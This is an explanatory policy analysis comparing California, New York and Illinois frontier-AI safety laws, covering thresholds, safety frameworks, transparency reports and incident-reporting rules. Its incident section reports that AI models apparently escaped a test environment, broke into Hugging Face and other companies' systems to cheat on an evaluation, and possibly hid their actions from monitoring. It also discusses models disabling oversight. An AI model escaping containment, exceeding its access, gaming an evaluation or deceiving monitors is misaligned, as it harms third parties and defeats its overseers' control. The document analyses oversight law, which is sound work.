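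New York can sue a foreign company that has American offices or customers, but it would have much more trouble collecting a fine from a lab in Hangzhou whose only link to the state is a model file that New Yorkers downloaded. The state couldn't hold the bank in Albany responsible instead, because the bank didn't train the model.

### Is training compute a good test?

Third Way, a think tank, says that training compute is the most common way for laws to define a frontier model. A developer can estimate compute from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens, and so know whether the law will apply before buying any computing time. A test of dangerous abilities can't be run until the model exists. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, so compute is a rough indicator of danger, though a weak one for any particular model.

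A compute threshold can miss capable models because developers keep finding ways to train them with less computation. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. Yet both Newsom's experts and the trade groups cited DeepSeek as proof that a small developer could matter.

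California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53's findings, archived in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might need further legislation. Their stated aim was to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. The reasoning is that a new danger should usually appear first in the largest models, where the law requires developers to look for it. This provides an early warning but does nothing about a smaller developer that reproduces the same ability a year later, perhaps with weaker safeguards and no duty to tell anyone.

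Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, widens the gap. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of a larger model's output takes about 3 × 10^24 operations. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but MultiState reports that the final version left them out of the definition. The California and Illinois measures don't mention them.

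A large developer's own distilled models can fall outside the laws too, since its framework has to cover only its frontier models. One possible exception is a small model made by trimming and retraining the large one. This looks like a "material modification" of an existing model, so the computing used to train the original should count. A new model that only learns from the large model's answers fits that phrase less easily. The best argument for leaving distillation out is that the larger model's tests should already have revealed most of what the smaller one can do, though they may reveal little about whether the smaller one kept the safeguards.

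The laws also don't count computing done when a model is used. Generating text takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens operations. If the model with 500 billion active parameters writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem, it uses about 10^16 operations. If it writes 10 million tokens, it uses about 10^19 and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. Its training total stays at 9 × 10^25 operations, so no duty arises.

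Counting the computing used to run a model would be difficult, though, because the amount depends on the customer and the developer can't know it before release. The laws do count the reinforcement learning that teaches many models to make good use of extra computing time. For models already above the threshold, the better remedy is to test them with generous amounts of computing, but the statutes leave that choice to the developer.

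These objections show that the threshold of 10^26 operations is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. It is easier to defend as the first filter that Bommasani and colleagues had in mind, as long as someone keeps updating it. Even then, it can only narrow the list of models that deserve attention, and it will miss any dangerous model trained with less compute.

### Is revenue a good test?

Revenue alone doesn't subject a company to these requirements; it must also train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Critics of the revenue threshold usually complain that it burdens rich companies whose models are harmless. For example, a retailer with $10 billion in sales that trained a frontier model to answer customers' questions would need a framework, risk assessments and, in Illinois, yearly audits. It could avoid these requirements by using someone else's model or training a smaller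 one. If it did train a general-purpose model that large, neither the retailer nor the state could know the model was harmless until someone had tested it.

A more worrying case is a startup that raises billions of dollars and trains a model well above the threshold but has almost no sales. It would have only the lighter duties, such as the short transparency report, and would face none of the main fines. The revenue test also applies a year late, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer in 2028. A test based on investment or spending would catch such a startup sooner, but companies already calculate their revenue, and officials can check it against ordinary accounts.

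### Changing the definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. The department must aim for definitions that cover "well-resourced frontier developers", so it could recommend a test other than revenue. It must also consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. If a federal law or regulation defines the same terms, the department must follow it where doing so suits the purposes of SB 53.

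The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. Ziosi and coauthors list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

New York's AI office must include any changes it recommends to the act in a yearly report starting in 2028. It can write rules to carry out the act and may consider additional reporting requirements, but the act doesn't expressly let it change either threshold. Illinois's emergency management agency must make its first recommendations by January 2029. A separate Illinois bill, the *AI Safety Measures Act*, would have given the state's technology department a review role like California's, but it went back to a Senate committee in May 2026. The three states' reviews start a year apart, so the definitions will stay the same only if the legislatures coordinate or leave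 them unchanged.

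## What must developers test, publish and send to the state?

A large developer's main documents are its frontier AI framework, its transparency reports and its summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. New York and Illinois also require registration. The statutes list what each document must cover, but the developer chooses the tests and the passing scores. No agency can block a model's release on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

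### What the framework must contain

Most of the other duties refer back to the framework. In California, under the statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and accepted industry practice into the framework;
2. setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
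3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
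8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
10. assessing and managing the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Illinois and New York use the same list of subjects as California. But New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California and Illinois require them to describe only how they "approach" it.

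The difference could matter in court. Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model if novices using it complete a laboratory exercise twice as often as novices using a search engine. Another writes that it considers biological test results alongside other relevant factors. Both have addressed the second subject. An outsider could tell whether the first developer had broken its promise, but could hardly show that the other had. New York's attorney general could argue that the vaguer description lacks the required detail, which would be harder to argue in California.

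A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. None of the laws requires notice before the change takes effect, so a company could raise a danger threshold and not disclose it until up to 30 days later.

In all three states, a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, even if no harm results and it has published every document on its website. Before 2026, no state law on frontier AI required companies to follow their voluntary safety policies, though a company that ignored its policy might have been embarrassed.

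### The transparency report

To the short transparency report that every frontier developer owes, a large developer must add summaries of:

- the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework;
- the results;
- how far outside evaluators took part;
- anything else it did to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

The statute requires the risk summaries only from large frontier developers, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes them as a duty of all frontier developers.

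A company can put all this in a system card or model card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which its General Assembly said would help people verify claims about models. A researcher could then collect results from many reports automatically, though the act sets no common format for them.

The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, so a developer can post it when customers get access, and nobody outside the company has a right to read it before then.

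The developer also has some control over when it owes a new report. Companies update their models often, but the laws require a new report only for a "substantially modified" version. None of the statutes defines that term, and each developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. One company might count any retraining that improves the model's hacking ability, while another might count only a release under a new name. A court could reject an absurd definition.

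The third summary has a similar weakness. A developer must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the laws don't require it to hire any before a release. If none took part, readers at least learn that the results came only from the company.

### Risks from models inside the company

A developer may use a new model for months before releasing it, for example to write code or do research. The transparency report is due only at release, too late to cover risks while they are occurring during this period. These risks can be serious. A model with access to the company's systems might disable its own monitoring, and a thief might steal the weights before release.

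The summaries that large developers send to Cal OES address this gap. They are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule" and tells Cal OES in writing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains that companies can file these summaries, and reports of critical safety incidents, confidentially through the center.

New York gives its officials more control over timing. A developer may request a different schedule, but the state office must agree to it. The Illinois provision lets the developer specify the schedule but ends with the phrase "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", which could apply to the schedule or only to later updates. The agency probably must agree to the schedule, since the phrase would otherwise have little effect.

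Developers must send a summary of "any assessment", but the statutes don't fix how often they must do assessments. A company that assessed nothing during a quarter may have nothing to send. Its framework has to describe how it assesses internal use, so it can't ignore the subject, but a company that commits to one assessment a year would have little to put in its quarterly filings.

It is also unclear what officials will do with what they receive. California requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports and publish yearly totals, but has no such requirement for the internal-use summaries. Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause that lets it pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government does not mention them. New York expressly lets its office share the summaries with other government bodies,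 so it would have clearer authority to pass on one that revealed a danger of concern to federal security agencies.

### Registration in New York and Illinois

New York's registration rule is nearly the same as Illinois's and starts on the same day, January 1, 2027. In both states, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the state's costs.

Under the act published by the New York State Senate, the statement identifies the company, the names it does business under, its headquarters, its New York offices and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer lists only owners of 50 percent or more, so a developer that goes public might have no owners to list.

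With these details, the state knows whom to call and who controls the company. They don't cover how dangerous the company's models are, although officials in both states can ask for further information on the form. New York's statement lasts two years and Illinois's lasts one. A developer must file sooner if the model changes owners or other reported information changes materially. A private company that gains a new 5 percent investor would probably have to update both statements.

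New York developers file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, seven weeks before the deadline. Spangler reported in September that the new office had just hired its first full-time employee (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Developers fund the office in proportional shares, so it doesn't have to compete with other state spending, but funding alone won't supply staff who can judge a biological risk assessment.

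Illinois uses the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS), which, like Cal OES, is an emergency agency. IEMA-OHS also charges developers for its costs.

A large developer must publish its framework and transparency reports online, but it does not have to send them to any of these offices. DIGIT may consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks.

### False statements, redactions and secrecy

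The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements about how a developer manages that risk and, for large developers, whether they follow their frameworks. It applies outside official filings too. If a chief executive told an interviewer that a model could not help anyone build a weapon, after the company's tests had shown that it could, the statement could break the law.

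The ban excludes statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. California's legislators added this exception late in the bill's passage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It protects a company whose careful testing missed a problem, but it shouldn't protect one that avoided looking, because a confident claim without evidence is hard to call reasonable.

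Developers may redact what they publish when this is necessary to protect:

- trade secrets;
- the company's cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- national security.

Developers may also redact material to comply with another law. Some redaction is sensible, since a report on how a model helped with a nerve agent should not include instructions for making it. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

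Developers don't need officials' approval for the redactions, and none of the three laws expressly gives the receiving offices a right to see the full framework. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general that right. Under SB 53, the attorney general would presumably have to seek the redacted text through an investigation or a lawsuit. In Illinois, the outside auditor will see unredacted versions of the published documents.

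Documents that go only to the state are better protected from disclosure. All three states exempt incident reports and reports on internal-use risks from public-records laws. California and Illinois exempt whistleblowers' reports too, and Illinois also exempts auditors' working papers and unredacted audit reports. California's legislators reasoned that releasing such information could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident.

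New York's exemption has a drafting error. It refers to internal-use reports under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably protect the reports anyway, because the act elsewhere requires DIGIT to receive them confidentially.

### Is there a named test, a pass mark or a power to block release?

The statutes refer often to "assessments" and "thresholds", which can make them sound stricter than they are.

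None of the laws specifies which tests developers must run. The definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, autonomous crime and cyberattacks, and loss of control, so a framework that ignored biological weapons would be hard to defend. But the developer chooses how to test for these dangers. It could run a controlled trial with human volunteers, give the model a written exam, or ask specialists to review its answers, and these methods can give very different results for the same model.

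None of the laws sets a pass mark for safety tests. If a model crosses one of the developer's own thresholds, the only consequences are those the developer committed to in its framework, such as extra safeguards or a delayed release.

No agency can block a release on safety grounds. New York and Illinois bar a large developer from operating without a current disclosure statement or without paying its share of the costs. This is the closest any of the laws comes to requiring a license, but a company can meet the condition by filing accurate information about itself and paying its share. If it doesn't file, the office can charge it $1,000 a day after a hearing. The act provides no procedure for refusing a statement because the model failed a test, or for ordering a model offline.

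The main enforcement clauses provide for civil penalties, which an attorney general must seek in court. They don't mention an order to withdraw a model. An attorney general might seek such an order under another law, but would have to show that the other law applied.

Spangler reports that Governor Hochul said New York could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The RAISE Act would be a doubtful basis for such a rule, because the only new requirements it invites DIGIT to consider are about reporting and publication. A company can satisfy a reporting rule by disclosing that it has no kill switch, so requiring one would probably take a new law.

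### How New York dropped its release standard

New York's legislature originally took a stricter approach. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This resembled the central rule of SB 1047. The June version of RAISE set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It did not, however, require the public transparency reports that SB 53 did.

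Hochul then negotiated changes and signed the original bill on December 19, 2025. New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed corrections, known as chapter amendments, early the next year. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul described the deal, which included a new office to receive reports, and wrote that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement".

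Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that Hochul signed the bill a week after President Trump's order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Because the bill's text was close to California's, New York could more easily answer the complaint that every state was inventing its own rules, but it also gave up the one provision that would have made some model releases illegal.

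Legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026. It repealed and replaced the original article. MultiState describes much of the new text as a copy of the California law, with several provisions of the earlier RAISE Act preserved. The amendment kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, dropped the ban on unreasonably risky models, and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendment cleared the legislature on March 11 and Hochul signed it on March 27.

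Published accounts give different dates because Hochul signed two texts, the original and an amended version. Developers have to comply with the amended version. It refers to the original as a chapter "of the laws of 2025", which confirms that the original became law when she signed it that year.

The amendment also moves the effective date to January 1, 2027. The original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which would have been in March 2026. The New York State Senate's online copy of the statute gives the January date, but Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law firm's alert, gives July 1, 2027, which is six months too late.

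### When the duties begin

Sources differ by a day on when Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives July 7, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives July 6, and Capitol News Illinois reported that he signed it on a Monday, which was the 6th.

Both law firms say the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its text delays the framework and outside audit requirements until January 1, 2028. It gives no separate date for the transparency report or the internal-use summaries, so those requirements presumably begin in 2027.

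During 2027, a large developer in Illinois must summarize the assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois won't yet require it to have a framework. The company should already have one because California requires it. The gap would matter only if a court or Congress set the California law aside.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving office | Cal OES | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | IEMA-OHS; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
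| Framework | From January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Description required | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" them | Same as California |
| Transparency report | From January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Presumably from January 1, 2027; summaries must be machine-readable |
| Internal-use summaries | From January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Presumably from January 1, 2027 |
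| Usual schedule for those summaries | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Who can change that schedule | Developer, within reason | Developer and office together | Probably developer and agency together |
| Registration | None | From January 1, 2027, renewed every two years | From January 1, 2027, renewed every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
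| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from January 1, 2028 |
| Names a test | No | No | No |
| Sets a pass mark | No | No | No |
| Lets an agency block an unsafe model | No | No | No |

A federal rule could eventually replace some of these state requirements. California and New York let state offices accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois would treat a developer that met a suitable federal rule as complying with its whole act. To qualify, the federal rule would have to require outside audits at least as strict as the state's.

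### One release, step by step

Consider a privately held developer that had $2 billion in revenue in 2027 and sells access in all three states. It has been above the $500 million line for several years. It begins using a new frontier model internally in December 2027 and releases it on March 15, 2028. It owes the following:

| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The public, on the company's website | In place before the release; reviewed at least once a year |
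| New York disclosure statement | DIGIT | On file before the release; if first filed on January 1, 2027, due for renewal by January 1, 2029 |
| Illinois disclosure statement | IEMA-OHS | On file before the release; if first filed on January 1, 2027, renewed by January 1, 2028 |
| Transparency report, with the four risk summaries | The public, on the company's website | By the moment of release on March 15, 2028 |
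| Machine-readable copy of the summaries, for Illinois | The public | By the moment of release |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Cal OES, DIGIT and IEMA-OHS | Every three months, unless another schedule applies |
| Revised framework, with reasons | The public, on the company's website | Within 30 days of any material change |
| Illinois audit report | The public, with a redacted copy to IEMA-OHS and the attorney general | Within 30 days of receiving the report from the auditor it must hire for 2028 |
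| Incident report | Cal OES, DIGIT, IEMA-OHS and the Illinois attorney general | Only if a critical safety incident occurs: 15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two |

A company can use one framework and one transparency report for all three states if it follows the strictest version of each rule, including New York's level of detail and Illinois's machine-readable format. It can probably reuse the text of its internal-use summaries too, but has to file them separately. The second and third laws therefore mostly add registration, fees and the Illinois audit.

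Officials may know little about the model before March 15. If the company assessed its own internal use of the model in December, a summary could reach the three offices in early 2028. That summary would be the only required document likely to describe the model's dangers before customers can use it, and the public would not see the summary.

Suppose testing in February shows that the model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon. If the company's framework forbids release until safeguards reduce the risk, releasing the model anyway would break the law in all three states. If the framework allows release after senior managers review the result, the company can hold the review, summarize the finding in its transparency report and release the model on schedule.

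### Do companies write their own rules?

Developers largely write their own safety frameworks, and the laws give them a reason to write loose ones, because an attorney general can enforce a precise promise more easily than a vague one. A cautious company that commits to strict thresholds therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless rival that commits to almost nothing. Lawyers may well advise a developer with a detailed voluntary policy to shorten it.

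Supporters reply that nobody yet knows which rules to write. Testers still disagree about how to measure whether a model makes a weapon easier to build, and a test written into law could soon be out of date. Publishing different methods lets researchers compare them and gives lawmakers a better basis for writing rules later.

The laws also accommodate new standards as the field matures. A framework must cover how the developer uses national and international standards, so the developer would have to address a new standard once a respected body had published it. The developer could explain why it had not adopted the standard, but would find it harder to ignore.

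California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the risks. New York's amended act has the same passage. Neither act makes due care a general legal duty, although SB 1047 would have.

The immature science of AI testing is a good reason for states not to require a specific test, but a weaker reason to leave out other requirements. A state could require each developer to say in advance which result would stop a release, or to give notice before loosening a threshold. Neither rule would require officials to know the right test, and both would make it harder for a developer to change a commitment after seeing an unfavorable result.

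Reports from different companies can also be hard to compare. The findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the operative sections standardize little beyond the list of subjects. One developer can report that its model helped 30 percent of novices finish a task, and another that its model stayed below an internal level called "high". A reader can't tell which model is more dangerous. Whatever test they chose, developers could report a few basic facts in the same way, such as how many people took part, whether the safeguards were on, and how long the model had to work.

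DIGIT could ask for some of those facts by rule. Cal OES and IEMA-OHS have no comparable general power, so the California and Illinois legislatures would probably have to make the change.

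## Which safety incidents must be reported, and how did the rules work in 2026?

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which all three define identically. In most cases, developers must report only after someone has been hurt or a disaster has happened. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems, and California said the event fell below its reporting threshold.

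### The four kinds of incident

Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), any of these is a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

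Deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The injury requirement matters most for stolen weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until it led to someone's injury. By then the service could have had the model for months, and investigators might struggle to connect the injury to the theft.

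A single injury is enough to require a report, and the statute does not define "bodily injury". If a frontier model running a warehouse robot escaped its operator's control and broke a worker's wrist, the developer would have to report it. If the model escaped and copied a million medical records without injuring anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer.

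The threshold for catastrophic harm is much higher, because the definition involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The wording leaves some room for argument. Suppose a model helps a terrorist release a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds of people but kills ten. The developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized, since the toll stayed under 50. The state could reply that a foreseeable danger had materialized and caused ten deaths. The developer's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, though the result is hard to defend. The loss-of-control category wouldn't cover this case, because the terrorist controlled the model throughout.

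Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. A report at that stage is useful because a model that hides its actions from its supervisors may do something worse later. The exception for evaluations is sensible, since researchers often test whether models will deceive them, and every test that found deception would otherwise require a report. But the developer must judge whether the behavior showed a "materially increased" risk, and the statute includes no method for measuring the increase.

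### When each clock starts

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it has | learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
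| Reports about models below the computing threshold | Encouraged | Not mentioned | Encouraged |

New York's shorter deadline came out of the negotiations over the RAISE Act. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed California's approach, which gave companies 15 days and applied only once an incident had definitely occurred. Legislators won the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test. Illinois adopted both. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* confirms the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines in the signed law.

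When the reporting period starts can matter more than how many days it lasts. Suppose a developer's monitoring system flags odd behavior on March 1, 2027. By March 4, engineers have good evidence that a model has been hiding its actions from them in a way that meets the definition, and the company's investigation confirms it on March 22. A report would be due in New York and Illinois by March 7. If "discovering" an incident means confirming it, California's report would be due on April 6, a month later. California's attorney general could argue that the company discovered the incident on March 4, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

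The act published by the New York State Senate gives two starting points for the reporting deadline, joined by "or", so a developer might claim the later one. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. In both states, that test depends on the facts the developer has learned, so a company can't postpone the deadline by putting off its conclusion that an incident occurred.

The 24-hour rule is weaker than it looks because it applies only when the imminent danger comes from "a critical safety incident", and three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have happened already. If a developer learned that its model had helped someone prepare a chemical attack for the next day, the rule, read literally, would not require a warning, because no critical safety incident would have occurred yet. California legislators added the rule with almost this situation in mind. A court might interpret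 the rule broadly to fit that purpose, and most companies would surely call the police anyway.

The report is short. The developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, describes it in plain language and, on the California and New York forms, states whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but none of the three laws requires it to.

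Several bills in Congress would create federal incident reporting requirements. If a federal rule replaced New York's, developers would still have to send copies of their federal reports to the state. The California and Illinois laws do not include that condition.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website where developers store and share AI models. The models had escaped from a secure test environment and acted autonomously to cheat on an evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

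The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental model, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the models had reached systems at more outside organizations than it first reported, including those of customers at other AI infrastructure companies.

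The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public found out about the hack because OpenAI announced it.

For three of the four categories, the state's conclusion is easy to follow:

- Stolen weights: even if the models had reached another developer's frontier model, the category requires death or bodily injury, and the published accounts describe an attack on computer systems that physically hurt no one.
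- Catastrophic harm: the models did two things on the statute's list, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But nothing published suggests casualties or damage anywhere near the statutory amounts.
- Loss of control: OpenAI plainly lost control of the models for a time. Again, no one was injured.

The deception category is harder to rule out. Kahn and Forlini describe the breakout as secret and its purpose as cheating, which sounds like deception of the developer. The models also got around OpenAI's controls, but they could have done so without deceiving OpenAI. Their techniques were probably deceptive in the statute's sense if they disguised what they were doing so that OpenAI's monitoring would miss it, but may not have been if they only broke through a barrier.

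OpenAI could also cite the exception for evaluations, but this argument looks weak because the exception covers a test designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing the models' cybersecurity skills, and presumably did not design the exercise to find out whether they would escape and attack a real company.

Its better argument is that the behavior did not meet the last condition, which requires demonstrating a materially increased catastrophic risk. Models trying to raise a test score had not shown that they could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. However, they did attack real companies without being instructed to, and the statute names autonomous cyberattacks as one route to catastrophe. An official could reasonably have decided either way on whether the condition was met.

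So the state's reading is defensible, but it depends on details of what the models concealed. That is an odd basis for applying a public-safety rule, because Hugging Face's systems were just as exposed whether the models tricked OpenAI's monitoring or broke through its barriers.

The stricter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have changed whether the Hugging Face incident had to be reported, even if those laws had been in force, because a developer with 72 hours to report still has to report only what the law's definition covers. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the reasonable-belief test as an added protection, and the test does help when a company is unsure what happened. After the Hugging Face incident, however, the main question was whether the law covered what had happened.

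SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

### What OpenAI and Wiener wanted

A month later OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed. In its words, quoted by Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes it as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI made the request on August 21 and had two main proposals:

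1. The law should cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and developers should have to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past an outside party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.
2. Developers should have stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, so that models can't get around internal security.

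OpenAI's definition has no injury requirement, and it fits the Hugging Face incident closely. Changing the stage at which the law applies would probably have made less difference than changing the definition. SB 53 doesn't limit critical safety incidents to released models, and its reporting form already includes a question about internal use. One gap is that a model still in training isn't a frontier model under the statute until it passes 10^26 operations.

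The proposed definition would also leave out a model that sabotaged its own developer's monitoring but never touched anyone else's systems, and a thief who copied the weights. A duty to monitor is separate from a duty to report, so unless legislators also added the conduct it defines to the list of critical safety incidents, a developer that found a break-in through monitoring would not have to report it to the state.

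Senator Wiener called the veto of SB 1047 a mistake, Pho reports. The incident gives him a good case on incident reporting, but a much weaker one for the rest of the bill. SB 1047 would have required reports of events that only raised the risk of harm, and an unplanned attack on several companies would probably have met that test. But Wiener also wrote SB 53, and a bill could have copied SB 1047's reporting rule without its ban on releasing dangerous models or its yearly audits.

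### What the later incidents added

Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, and that none of these triggered California's law either. With three companies involved, it was hard to blame the problem on one laboratory's carelessness. The disclosures also showed how much California was relying on voluntary announcements. A company has good reasons to announce a break-in when the victim might do so first, but less reason to announce an escape that nobody outside noticed.

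Constantin also reports that a breakout by OpenAI's agents had been going on for months before the Hugging Face hack. Every deadline described above depends on what the developer has discovered or learned, so a company that monitors its models poorly may never have to report such an incident. Unlike a shorter deadline, the monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed would help with this problem.

OpenAI was still disclosing rogue activity by its agents in the autumn. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company for more details about its security, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* also links the subpoena to a series of incidents. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, blaming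 the hack on the company's lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

Bonta could therefore investigate an event that OpenAI had no clear duty to report. But a subpoena is slow, and an incident report is supposed to reach officials while they can still warn other possible victims. Duball's account appeared on October 2, more than ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and the investigation began only because of that announcement.

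### Should developers have to report near misses?

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required reporting of known cases of critical harm and of any incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025). The final act replaced this with California's definition, in which only the deception category has a similar test based on increased risk.

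California already requires near-miss reports in another industry, amusement rides. Under the state's *Labor Code section 7914*, a ride's operator must telephone the state immediately after a death or an injury that needs more than first aid. The operator must also call after a "major mechanical failure", such as a structural failure or a restraint failure serious enough to compromise safety. This applies even if a roller coaster's restraints fail on an empty car, so the state learns of the problem before it injures someone.

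SB 53's own findings support the same approach for AI, describing incident reports as a way to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". If most reports are required only after an injury, officials will learn little about emerging risks. Ziosi and coauthors argue that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The main objection to a wider rule is that it could flood Cal OES with trivial reports. AI models often misbehave in tests, and finding misbehavior is one purpose of testing. If a company ran 10,000 agent tests a week and the model tried to get around a restriction in one of every thousand, a rule that covered every attempt would produce about ten reports a week from that company alone. Cal OES would have to review each one. Lawyers would tell companies to report anything doubtful, and an important report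 could go unread. Ziosi and coauthors list how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make.

A broad rule might also discourage testing, because a developer that must report every bad result has a reason to run fewer difficult tests. Confidentiality reduces this problem, but a company may still not want to give the attorney general's colleagues a list of its failures.

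New York's original wording shows how a near-miss rule can be too broad, because almost any new model with better hacking skills provides evidence of increased risk. Developers would have had to decide whether a good benchmark score was an "incident", and they would have reached different answers.

The amusement-ride law avoids much of this trouble. It names the parts whose failure matters and leaves out some foreseeable malfunctions. A comparable AI rule could require a report when:

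- a model gains unauthorized access to a system outside its developer's control;
- a model leaves a test environment that the developer had relied on to contain it;
- someone steals a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

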